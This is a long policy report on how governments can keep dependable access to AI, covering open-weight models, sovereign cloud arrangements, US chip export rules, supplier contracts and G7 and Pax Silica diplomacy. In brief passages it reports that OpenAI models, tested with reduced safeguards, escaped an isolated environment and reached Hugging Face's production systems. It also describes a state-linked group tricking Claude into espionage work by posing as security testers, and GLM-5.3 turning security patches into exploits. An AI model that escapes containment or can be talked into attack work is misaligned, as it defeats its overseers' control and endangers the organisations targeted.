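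Epoch AI, which does not sell models, reported a finding that is at least as worrying. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The victim would only have to click on a link. A criminal gang can easily afford that, and if the gang ran the model itself, the model's developer could not cut off its access.

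Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need the same abilities, and that with a closed model, the provider and its government decide who counts as a defender. The export order made this a serious argument, since American defenders got Mythos 5 back before foreign ones. In July 2026, during a test with reduced safeguards, several OpenAI models broke out of an environment the company thought was isolated and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, the platform from which most people download open weights. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

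Attackers can misuse closed models too. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked Claude into doing 80–90% of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. The group claimed to be testing security. But Anthropic noticed the campaign because the requests passed through its servers. If the group had run K3 on its own hardware, no company would have been able to notice.

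Moonshot has tried a different approach with K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), it measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced that ability before releasing the weights. This should last longer than a refusal, because the user has to teach the model a skill instead of just getting around a safeguard. A well-resourced attacker could probably do that. Reducing the ability also makes the model less useful to people defending a hospital against such attacks.

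The objection is strongest for frontier models and weakest for those that only match what has been on sale for half a year. During that half-year, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair many flaws before attackers get an equally capable free tool. This argument holds only if defenders outside the United States have that access, so Washington weakens its own best case against Chinese open weights when it restricts access for foreign partners.

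Anyone who can recall a model can also cut off a customer. A government that wants insurance against losing its tax assistant therefore needs a model that nobody can take back, and criminals will have that model too. One more ministry downloading K3 adds practically no risk, since the weights are already public. Companies and governments face a harder choice when they decide on the next release.

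### Washington and Beijing could stop the next release

Moonshot's American rivals say that Chinese companies catch up partly through distillation, which means training on the answers of closed models. In February 2026 Anthropic named Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax as companies doing this, and said it had traced more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot's campaign. The pressure grew in the autumn. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary from 26 October, lists action by three American security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI), new complaints from Anthropic, and OpenAI's first public report on its efforts against distillation.

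Moonshot denies copying and says K3 improved mainly because of original changes to the model's design, several of which it has published. But a company can invent a better design and also train on a rival's answers. The commentary adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after the American companies had strengthened their defences, but K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which Moonshot had trained before then. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking. If the closed models refused to write attacks, Moonshot would have had few good answers to copy. But K3 would also be weak at hacking if Moonshot had put little effort into that area.

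For a ministry in Nairobi, whether the allegation is true matters less than how the United States responds. Some American measures would hardly affect the ministry's copy of K3. Better defences against distillation, for example, might only weaken or delay the next Kimi model.

Sanctions on Moonshot would have a greater effect. American cloud companies would have to stop dealing with it, and those large enough to need a separate licence from it could no longer sign one. Hugging Face, an American company, might take down the weights. Other hosts could drop K3 out of caution, much as ProcoliX turned down the International Criminal Court. The ministry's file would still work, but if it had relied on renting K3 from an American cloud, its insurance would fail at the same time as many other people's. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are both more capable as a hedge and more politically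 exposed than people commonly assume.

Some in the American industry object to open weights altogether. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in July that the dominance of open weights could lead to "full AI communism", according to Krywko. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so its staff have a stake in the question. Amazon's decision to publish Ergo shows that American companies do not all agree.

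Ergo lets governments avoid Chinese models but adds about three months to the delay. Ergo is also subject to American law. Export rules generally do not cover technology that is already publicly available, so the Commerce Department would struggle to restrict Ergo now. The department could more easily send Amazon a letter before the next release, as it did with Anthropic.

Beijing has similar power over Moonshot. In 2020, while the United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need permission for export. It could add model weights in the same way. So far it has not stopped Moonshot, which released the weights of K3.1 Pro on the date it had promised.

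Moonshot could also choose to stop publishing its models' weights, as Meta did with its Muse models. Its terms are already getting stricter. The licence for K2, released in July 2025, required only that very large commercial users display the model's name, whereas K3's requires large hosting companies to negotiate with Moonshot. Publishing K3's weights let other companies serve customers Moonshot didn't have the capacity for. If Moonshot buys enough chips to serve them itself, it will have less reason to publish the weights of its next model.

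## Hosting AI at home: national data centres and imported chips

A government that has downloaded Kimi K3 still needs machines to run it on. It can build a data centre or buy one of the products that American technology companies sell as "sovereign" AI. These products differ widely in who can read the data, change the model or turn it off. Most also run on American chips, and the US government can stop a country from importing more.

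### Four arrangements sold as sovereign

In the simplest arrangement, such as Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, an American company still runs the service but stores the data in the customer's country. Stanford HAI explains that customers can keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and revoke access at any time, which makes the stored data unreadable to Microsoft. This works well for archives, but a model has to process the text of a question to answer it. If a tax ministry put its childcare assistant on this cloud, the machines would have to decrypt each question briefly. Confidential computing can protect the text while it is decrypted, but neither technique gives the ministry any control over the model.

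A second arrangement puts a local company in charge of foreign technology. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs a version of Google's cloud in France. Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, does the same with Microsoft's Azure. French staff control access to the systems, so Google could not simply log in and close a ministry's account. But Google still writes the software. If the US government ordered Google to stop supplying S3NS, the service would probably keep running for a while, but without security fixes.

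Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between these two. It is separate from the company's global network and only EU residents operate it, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. Stanford HAI considers this arrangement weaker legal protection than the French partnerships.

In the third arrangement, the customer runs a closed model on machines with no outside connection. Google Distributed Cloud can run Google's Gemini models this way, inside a government building and under the control of local staff. Google could not switch the model off remotely, and the government would choose when to install updates. The government would have the weights on its premises, but they would be sealed so that its engineers could not examine them. Stanford HAI reports doubts about how disconnected such systems are.

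The last arrangement is a state-owned centre that runs open-weight models. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened fully in July 2025, can run such models, though its computing time goes mainly to researchers rather than public services.

| Arrangement and example | Weights | Encryption keys | Updates | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data stored locally (Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud) | The model company or Microsoft | The customer, if it chooses to | Microsoft and the model company | Microsoft, or the US government through an order |
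| Foreign cloud, local operator (S3NS) | The model's maker, unless the model is open-weight | S3NS and its customers | Google writes them and S3NS installs them | S3NS, though Google could stop supplying software |
| Closed model on disconnected machines (Google Distributed Cloud) | A sealed copy on site | The customer | Google supplies them and the customer decides when to install them | The customer, though Google could refuse repairs or a new licence |
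| State-owned centre with open weights (Isambard-AI) | The centre | The centre | The centre | The centre and the government that funds it |

In practice, these arrangements differ in how long a service would last if Washington ordered the supplier to stop. The first kind could go down within hours, as Fable 5 did. S3NS could probably continue until somebody found a serious flaw that only Google could fix. A disconnected machine might run until its licence expired or its parts failed, and a state-owned centre until its chips wore out. These are estimates, because no publicly known American order has cut off a system of the last three kinds.

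OpenAI's programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, often combines the first arrangement with a new data centre. In June 2026, Stanford HAI found 18 initiatives under the programme, about half of them linked to Stargate, the company's data-centre project. Partner countries can adapt OpenAI's models to local languages and run them on local machines, but they cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems.

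### How American law reaches a server in France

Storing data at home does not put it beyond the reach of American courts. In 2013 American investigators demanded a customer's emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and the case went to the Supreme Court. Before the judges ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, which requires companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control, wherever the server is. A French data centre therefore offers little legal protection against American demands for data if Microsoft runs it.

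Two Microsoft France executives, Anton Carniaux and Pierre Lagarde, testified to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025 (French Senate, *Convocation*, 2025). According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the senators asked about data that Microsoft receives from UGAP, a central purchasing body for schools and town halls. All About Industries' *Microsoft confirms US access to EU data even with local hosting* reports that Carniaux, the legal director, said under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He added that this had never happened.

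ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* gives Microsoft's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* reports that the company would first challenge a demand for data.

The testimony was candid, but the danger it described is narrower than general access to French files. The CLOUD Act serves criminal investigations, and investigators usually need a judge's warrant to read somebody's messages. The law is still a problem for accountability because an American court can forbid the company to tell its customer about the demand. If investigators obtained a French taxpayer's questions this way, the taxpayer and the ministry might never find out.

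Customers who hold their own encryption keys have some protection for stored files, because Microsoft could hand over only encrypted data. S3NS gives broader protection, because the company that holds the data answers to French courts. But the CLOUD Act covers only access to data. The US government would use export controls or sanctions to stop a service, and those could affect S3NS through its supplier.

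### The Emirati campus and its conditions

The United Arab Emirates is one of the two largest spenders on sovereign AI. Together with Japan, it accounts for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, according to CNAS. Its main project is a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati and American presidents unveiled in May 2025.

G42, the Emirati AI company that was reportedly discussing a local ChatGPT with OpenAI, is building the campus, and American companies will help operate it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The two governments also agreed to strengthen checks on who the customers are. To use the campus, an Emirati ministry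 would therefore normally have to go through an American company or another approved provider, even though the buildings are in its own country.

In return for being allowed to buy the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In November 2025 Washington authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them. The Middle East Institute called the condition a vague mandate and urged the department to publish the details. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which violations would lead G42 to lose its chips.

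The approval covers only part of what the campus needs. The campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that will start with 200 megawatts. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) cites an estimate that a server with 72 GB300 chips uses about 140 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts would power roughly 100,000 chips. By the same estimate, 35,000 chips would use about 68 megawatts, a third of the starting capacity and less than 2% of the planned 5 gigawatts. The rest would need further licences, whether for G42 or for American companies on the site, and each licence would give Washington another chance to set conditions.

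War has also shown that data centres in the Gulf are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in September Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that hosts American troops, as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that officials now expect to spread later parts of the project across the country, add air defences and perhaps put the most sensitive data inside mountains.

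A country that hosts its AI systems at home puts them within range of its enemies. A ministry that rents a model from a large cloud company may be able to switch to servers on another continent, unless the law requires its data to stay in the country. Estonia addressed this problem for its state registers by keeping backup copies in a data centre in Luxembourg that has legal protection similar to an embassy's. Governments could do the same with model weights and the records an assistant needs.

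The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were originally due in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025), but they were not ready by then. Workers have since finished the two buildings, and engineers are starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

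Abu Dhabi's government already has a smaller system, the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Sensitive data is supposed to stay in the emirate, but CNAS lists an American company, Oracle, as the system's operator.

The UAE has gained some bargaining power, because American companies want to use the campus to serve customers across the region and would lobby against an order that shut it down. The companies would protect an Emirati ministry only as long as their interests matched its own. The UAE has also given up its main alternative, Chinese technology, which would have been useful in a dispute with Washington.

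### What Britain can do with five megawatts

Isambard-AI cost £225 million, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and uses about 5 megawatts of power. The first part of Stargate UAE would use 200 megawatts, forty times as much. But a government needs far less computing power to run a finished model than to train a new one.

Moonshot recommends 64 chips for each copy of Kimi K3, so Isambard could run 85 copies at once if it did nothing else. However, its chips are not the newest, and their connections are slower than Moonshot's recommendation assumes. Even a fraction of that capacity would probably be enough for a tax assistant and many other public services. Isambard could also train a model like Switzerland's Apertus. The Swiss programme began with ten million hours on the same type of chip, which Isambard could supply in about eleven weeks.

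Isambard is too small to train models that compete with the best closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, which is 18 times as many as Isambard has. A training run that takes such a cluster three months would take Isambard more than four and a half years, even if the chips were equally fast, and the model would be long out of date by then. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 550,000 chips, a hundred times as many as Isambard.

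Britain does not expect public computing power to meet all its needs. According to Chatham House, Britain's AI action plan distinguishes capacity that the state owns or allocates, private capacity inside the country, and capacity from foreign partners. The Stargate UK project was supposed to add to the private capacity, but OpenAI shelved it without the government's agreement. Plans to host AI at home can therefore depend on a foreign company as much as renting a model does. Isambard was unaffected because the public had already paid for it.

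Even Isambard is only partly British, because Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company, built it around American chips. Britain can decide who uses the machine and which models it runs, but replacing it will require American permission, or at least no American objection.

### From three tiers to five named countries

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to set a single worldwide rule for who could import advanced AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, would get preferential access. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, would get almost none. All other countries, including the UAE and Switzerland, would face caps on the computing power they could import. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, if training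 those models had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Allies in the middle tier and the industry objected. In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. However, it did not formally repeal the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that this left companies unsure which parts were still valid.

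That uncertainty lasted until 19 November 2026, when an interim rule took effect and rescinded most of the old one, including the special category for model weights. Its removal may make little difference to a country that rents American models, because Commerce cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June without relying on that category.

The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, one including the UAE and another including Kazakhstan. According to Stanford HAI, American controls on Nvidia chips had already caused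 long delays to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

In the five named countries, the rule makes an exception for end users headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. Suppose Brazil's government wants 1,000 chips for a public centre that will run Kimi K3. The seller needs a licence, but may not need one if an American cloud company wants the same chips for its own data centre in São Paulo. Washington has a security reason for the difference, since it can supervise an American company more easily. But the rule makes it easier for Brazil to rent computing power from an American company than to own it.

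A second part of the rule now requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the parties know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. According to BIS (2026), this is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by using chips remotely in another country.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. To calculate this for a chip, one multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its score is

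1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, roughly a seventh of Isambard. A national data centre that covered its costs by renting spare capacity to a large Chinese company could easily exceed it.

Morrison Foerster points out that the control also covers later changes of use, even if the chips' current owner was not involved in the original sale. Data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The threat is about future chips because Washington has no obvious way to repossess those already installed. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January, so some details may change.

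The concern about diversion is reasonable. Johnson mentions reports that Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion with the company Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. But the five governments had no vote on the rule. BIS released it only days before it took effect, using a procedure that let it skip public comment beforehand. A country planning a data centre has to allow for the rules changing again before the building is ready.

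### The price of running a model and the price of training one

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that building the capacity to run models for a country's government and essential services would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Competing at the frontier costs billions and requires new spending with each generation.

| What a government pays for | Approximate cost | Size |
|---|---|---|
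| Fine-tuning an open-weight model for national use | Under $10 million per model | – |
| Independent testing and training of staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | – |
| National capacity to run models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Depends on demand |
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | 5,448 chips, 5 megawatts |
| A frontier cluster | $3–5 billion | 100,000 chips, 130–180 megawatts |
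| A very large AI data centre | Nearly $40 billion | 1 gigawatt |

These costs cover different things. The frontier figures are mainly for construction and equipment, but a laboratory also needs researchers, data and electricity. Industrial electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States, which raises the cost of every training run there. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run for a large frontier model to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

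Owning machines is rarely the cheapest way to run a model. Renting K3 cost 3.5 cents a question in July, so the $50 million cost of a national centre would buy 1.4 billion answers. Over five years, that is about 290 million a year, or roughly 120 a year for each person in Albania, and the comparison leaves out the centre's staff and electricity. Translating EU laws or checking invoices would use far more computing power than answering questions, so a busy government might come closer to breaking even. A small country should still treat most of the $50 million as spending on insurance.

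A country could instead buy a smaller backup system. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster work out at $30,000–50,000 per chip, including the rest of the equipment. At that price, a server with eight chips would cost $240,000–400,000. A server with eight of the newest chips, which can hold all of K3, would probably cost more. Two servers in different cities, costing perhaps a million dollars in total, could keep a tax assistant running at a reduced speed. The University of Cape Town is starting a shared centre for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million, according to CNAS, and expects about 100 users in its first year.

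### The foreign partners behind national projects

When the Center for a New American Security launched its index of sovereign AI projects in April 2026, about 70% of the projects had at least one foreign partner. By the August edition the share had fallen to 63%, because about half of the projects added since January disclosed no foreign partner. Four-fifths of the projects with foreign partners involved an American company. The index now covers 184 projects in 67 countries.

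The fall may not mean that countries are becoming more independent, because the figure depends on what projects disclose and whom the index counts as a partner. For instance, SK Telecom leads a South Korean project, A.X K1, whose listed partners are all Korean. They trained the model from scratch and published its weights, and a Korean ministry can run it without asking anyone abroad. But they used up to 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips to train it. If the United States stopped selling chips to South Korea, the consortium would have trouble training a successor.

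Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the index's infrastructure projects. Stanford HAI also found that Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries, often with the national telecoms company. Sales described as sovereign AI reportedly make up about 14% of Nvidia's revenue. Customers would find it hard to switch to another company's chips, since that can mean rewriting a lot of software. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay suggests that changing the cloud provider that runs a country's entire AI infrastructure would be much harder than changing cable companies.

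### Whether partial control is worth its price

Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can control every part of its AI supply, from minerals to applications, and recommend "managed interdependence". A government would list its dependencies, find second suppliers where it can, and require portable systems. They also warn that national projects can leave taxpayers with expensive machines that few people use. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give money to the Brookings Institution, where several of the researchers work, and would benefit if governments built less for themselves. But CNAS reaches a similar conclusion from its index, and finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China managing without American technology in the near future.

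Partial control can still be valuable, even to a government that owns only a few servers, because a ban on chip exports disrupts its use of AI much more slowly than an order to withdraw a model. If the United States stopped selling chips to Britain, Isambard would keep running its models, and British officials would probably have several years to find other chips, negotiate or move the work elsewhere.

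Hosting AI at home is worth a few million dollars a year for a service that people rely on every day, or for confidential work such as Ticino's translations. The case is weaker for a centre that costs hundreds of millions, unless researchers and companies will keep it busy, as they do at Isambard. It is weakest for a country that spends billions to catch up with the frontier, since it would still depend on imported chips and would probably end up with a worse model than it could download.

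The first arrangement, in which only the data stays at home, can satisfy a privacy law and may be worth buying for that reason. But paying extra for it would not protect a tax ministry against another June 2026. A ministry worried about that would do better to rent the stronger model at the ordinary price and spend the difference on its own server, with an open-weight model that its staff had already tested on last year's questions.

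## Promises of continued access: contracts and agreements between governments

A ministry that keeps renting a foreign model can ask for a promise that the service will continue. The supplier can include that promise in the contract, and the supplier's government can promise not to interfere. Companies have been fairly willing to make some kind of promise, but the US government has been much less willing, even when the European Union asked.

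### Microsoft's promises to Europe

On 30 April 2025 Microsoft announced a set of commitments to Europe, three of which deal with orders to stop service. The first is to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, using every legal means, including going to court. Microsoft said it would write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, and that the clause would bind the parent company as well as its subsidiaries.

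A foreign ministry would find it hard to challenge an American export order by itself. Microsoft can do so much more easily, and it has sued the US government before, including four times during Barack Obama's presidency. In June 2026 Anthropic chose to negotiate instead, and its standard terms gave customers no commitment that it would sue. Suing does not suspend an order, so Microsoft would have to obey during the case unless a judge froze the order, and permanently if it lost.

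The wording also fits past cutoffs poorly. It covers cloud operations in Europe, so an order aimed at one person, like the sanctions that cut Karim Khan off from his mailbox, might not count. The International Criminal Court is also neither a national government nor the Commission. The June order went to Anthropic, so Microsoft would have had no order of its own to contest when Anthropic's models disappeared from its cloud.

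Microsoft's second promise is to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court requires it to suspend services. This resembles escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and hands it over when an agreed event occurs. But the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 with a letter, without involving a court. If Microsoft received a similar letter, the promise, read literally, would leave customers without service until a court ruled against the company, though Microsoft might choose to act sooner.

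US export rules also apply to American software kept abroad, so passing the code from the Swiss repository to a German company could require a licence. The partners could probably go ahead if Washington had banned only Microsoft's own services. If it had restricted the software too, going ahead would risk American penalties, which ProcoliX feared enough to turn down the International Criminal Court.

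The partners would also need data centres and staff who know the software. Bleu in France and Delos in Germany are set up for this, but Microsoft promised only to "pursue arrangements" for its ordinary public cloud. The announcement mentions Microsoft's code but not OpenAI's weights, so a partner might restore the cloud that a ministry's assistant runs on without restoring the assistant's model.

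The third promise is a board made up entirely of European nationals, which oversees Microsoft's European data centres under European law. The board could refuse an instruction from headquarters to close a data centre, but it could not produce the next security update, and an American company would still own the business. The board might delay an American order, which would give customers some time to move.

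Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm of independent analysts, wondered whether the commitments were "more theatre or reality". It also noted that customers find it difficult and expensive to leave Microsoft's cloud. The promise to sue is real for a government whose contract includes it. The other two promises rely on arrangements that nobody has had to use, and they may encourage customers to become more dependent in the meantime.

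### The terms that ordinary customers accept

Most customers of AI companies get less than this. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard agreement for businesses lets the company suspend service whenever the law requires. OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, but it can skip the warning if necessary.

The same agreement lets OpenAI update its services periodically. If an update "materially reduces" what a service can do, OpenAI must email the customer, who then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of termination. The health ministry whose model fell from 920 right answers to 890 could rerun its test cases in that time, though its doctors might not finish reading the results. It would get no email if OpenAI had not noticed the fall or did not consider it material. If the ministry left, it might also have to pay the rest of any minimum spending it had agreed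 to, because the agreement waives this only for customers who terminate "for cause" and does not make clear whether an update that makes the service worse qualifies.

Once a year, a customer can ask for an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's security controls. A report on security controls would not help the losing bidder in Albania find out why the software had given its bid 82 points. OpenAI also treats the report as confidential, so an agency that received it could not simply pass it on to a bidder.

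OpenAI generally limits its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses. Suppose a ministry had paid $200,000 in that period and then spent $1 million replacing its assistant after OpenAI broke the agreement. It could recover at most $200,000, apart from exceptions such as gross negligence. It would also have to go to arbitration rather than court. If OpenAI had suspended the service because of a US order, the ministry would probably recover nothing, because the agreement allows such a suspension.

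Anthropic's terms are similar. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause under which Anthropic may suspend service if the law prohibits it, if providing it would become materially more expensive, or if a supplier cuts Anthropic off. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* describes the same 12-month limit and counts similar clauses at 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks, so a ministry would gain little by choosing a different standard contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also incorporate its policy on supported regions, so Anthropic can change who may use Claude by changing that policy.

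A large public buyer can negotiate better terms. But agreements between governments and AI companies are not always service contracts. The memorandum of understanding that Britain published with OpenAI in July 2025, for example, is voluntary and not legally binding, so a British ministry that lost access to its model could not sue under it.

### Guarantees that fail against a ban

The guarantees a ministry might negotiate are useful in ordinary disputes with a supplier, but most offer no protection if the supplier's government prohibits the service.

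| Guarantee | In an ordinary dispute | After a US ban on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes and shutdowns | The customer can claim damages if it gets too little | The order sets the deadline |
| Version pinning, which keeps a named version available until an agreed date | The company must keep the version running or pay | The version stops with everything else |
| Escrow of code or weights | The holder releases them if, say, the company goes bankrupt | The release may need an American licence |
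| Audit rights | The customer can demand records or tests | The customer keeps what it already has |
| Exit help | The company must return data and assist with the move | The customer can count only on help it has already had |

In the EU, help with leaving a supplier is partly a legal right. Since September 2025, the Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers switch, normally within 30 days after a notice period of at most two months. This helps a ministry that wants to leave because its supplier has raised prices, but it is much less useful when the supplier has to comply with an order within 90 minutes.

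A ministry can make these clauses more useful by asking for things in advance. It could have the supplier deliver its logs and test results every month, and it could keep its own copy of the examples used to fine-tune a closed model, so that it could repeat the fine-tuning on an open-weight one. A sealed copy of the weights on the ministry's own machines is safer than a copy in escrow, because nobody has to release it during a crisis. Few suppliers of the best models offer this, and a ministry with a small budget is unlikely to persuade them.

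### Trusted partners at the G7

Only the US government can promise not to issue an order cutting off access, and its allies began asking for that promise within days of the June shutdown. On 15 June Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

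The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, were meeting in Evian, France, that week. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomatic sources who said the leaders had discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told reporters he had made a forceful plea to the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself (Newsday, 2026). RUSI's account, that the allies met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive without discussing the order, is hard to reconcile with what the sources said and conflicts with Macron's statement.

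The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the trusted partners could have been either countries or companies. The choice would have made a large difference to public services. If Germany had been a partner, all its tax offices might have been covered. If the partners had been companies, a tax office might have had to find a supplier on the list, and an American official could later have removed that supplier.

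In their joint statement of 17 June, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI and asked officials and experts to study its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. They did not settle the access scheme, and techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports only that they discussed it.

The EU still had access to Anthropic's most powerful model by 10 September, nearly three months after the summit, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). This did not oblige the United States to allow access to the next model. Two weeks later, it became public that the White House had asked for new models to be withheld from Britain's testers, although Britain is a G7 member and one of America's closest allies.

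### Pax Silica and the export packages

The EU had made a more specific request in late June, when it joined Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative for an American-led supply chain in AI and chips. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the declaration. His first request was a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and AI models, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*. He did not receive even an informal guarantee.

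France had objected to joining the alliance until it received informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American controls on chip exports. Those controls matter to Europe because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. By Reiners's account, Europe received no assurance about what the alliance would supply.

Members could not have enforced much in any case. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the European Commission confirmed the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve Pax Silica Through AI* quotes text that only encourages "efforts to partner" on technologies including frontier models.

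Membership has not protected countries from new controls either. Singapore was among the first to sign, and Kazakhstan was due to join in June 2026, but the Commerce Department's November rule on advanced chips imposed licence requirements on both. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, distinguishes allies, who help build the technology, from clients, who buy access to it. A country with no chip industry and no AI laboratory is likely to be a client, with little to offer in return for a guarantee of continued access.

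The United States also sells its technology to other countries in bundles. Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025, and the Commerce Department runs it to promote "full-stack AI export packages", according to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. A package can combine chips, cloud services, models and applications, which helps governments that have few engineers. But the packages must comply with American export controls, so buying one does not exempt a government from later orders restricting exports. A government that bought every part from one country would also have more to lose if it were cut off than one that only rented a model.

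The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda, wants the programme to include stronger guarantees that adversaries will not gain access to American technology or tamper with it. A buyer, however, needs a guarantee that the technology will keep working.

### Whether a cutoff hurts the seller too much

Reiners thinks Europe's fears of a kill switch are overblown. Like Christakis, he sees the June order as a hasty safety measure and not an attack on allies. A government that wanted to coerce its allies would have better options than stopping its most profitable companies from selling to them.

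Others have made the same point as a warning to Washington. Macron said American AI companies could lose value if access to their models could be switched off so easily. Kerry argued in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) that the order damaged the government's own campaign to export American AI. Experts made a similar point in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) about the government's habit of improvising decisions on access to advanced models while cheap Chinese models are improving.

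American officials sometimes accept this argument. Reiners points out that in 2025 they relaxed controls on selling Nvidia's chips to China because they thought the controls were giving the market to the Chinese company Huawei. But those controls had begun in October 2022, so officials took about three years to act on the commercial argument. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A ministry that loses access to its model cannot know whether it will wait weeks or years to get it back.

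The company that loses money when access is cut off also does not decide whether to cut it. Anthropic opposed the June order and lost sales because of it, while the Commerce Department lost nothing directly. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, which also published Reiners's article, concludes that the United States has shown it can cut off access on its own, with immediate global effect and "without meaningful recourse" for its allies.

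The argument that sellers' commercial interests protect access is strongest for large markets. American companies would lobby hard against an order that cut off the whole EU for a year. They would hardly notice the loss of a tax ministry that spends $200,000 a year, and Microsoft can do without the International Criminal Court's business. The argument therefore offers little reassurance to a small country or an institution that Washington dislikes. Reiners himself does not think commercial interest is enough to reassure Europe, and wants the United States to guarantee access.

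### Europe had assurances about GPS and built Galileo anyway

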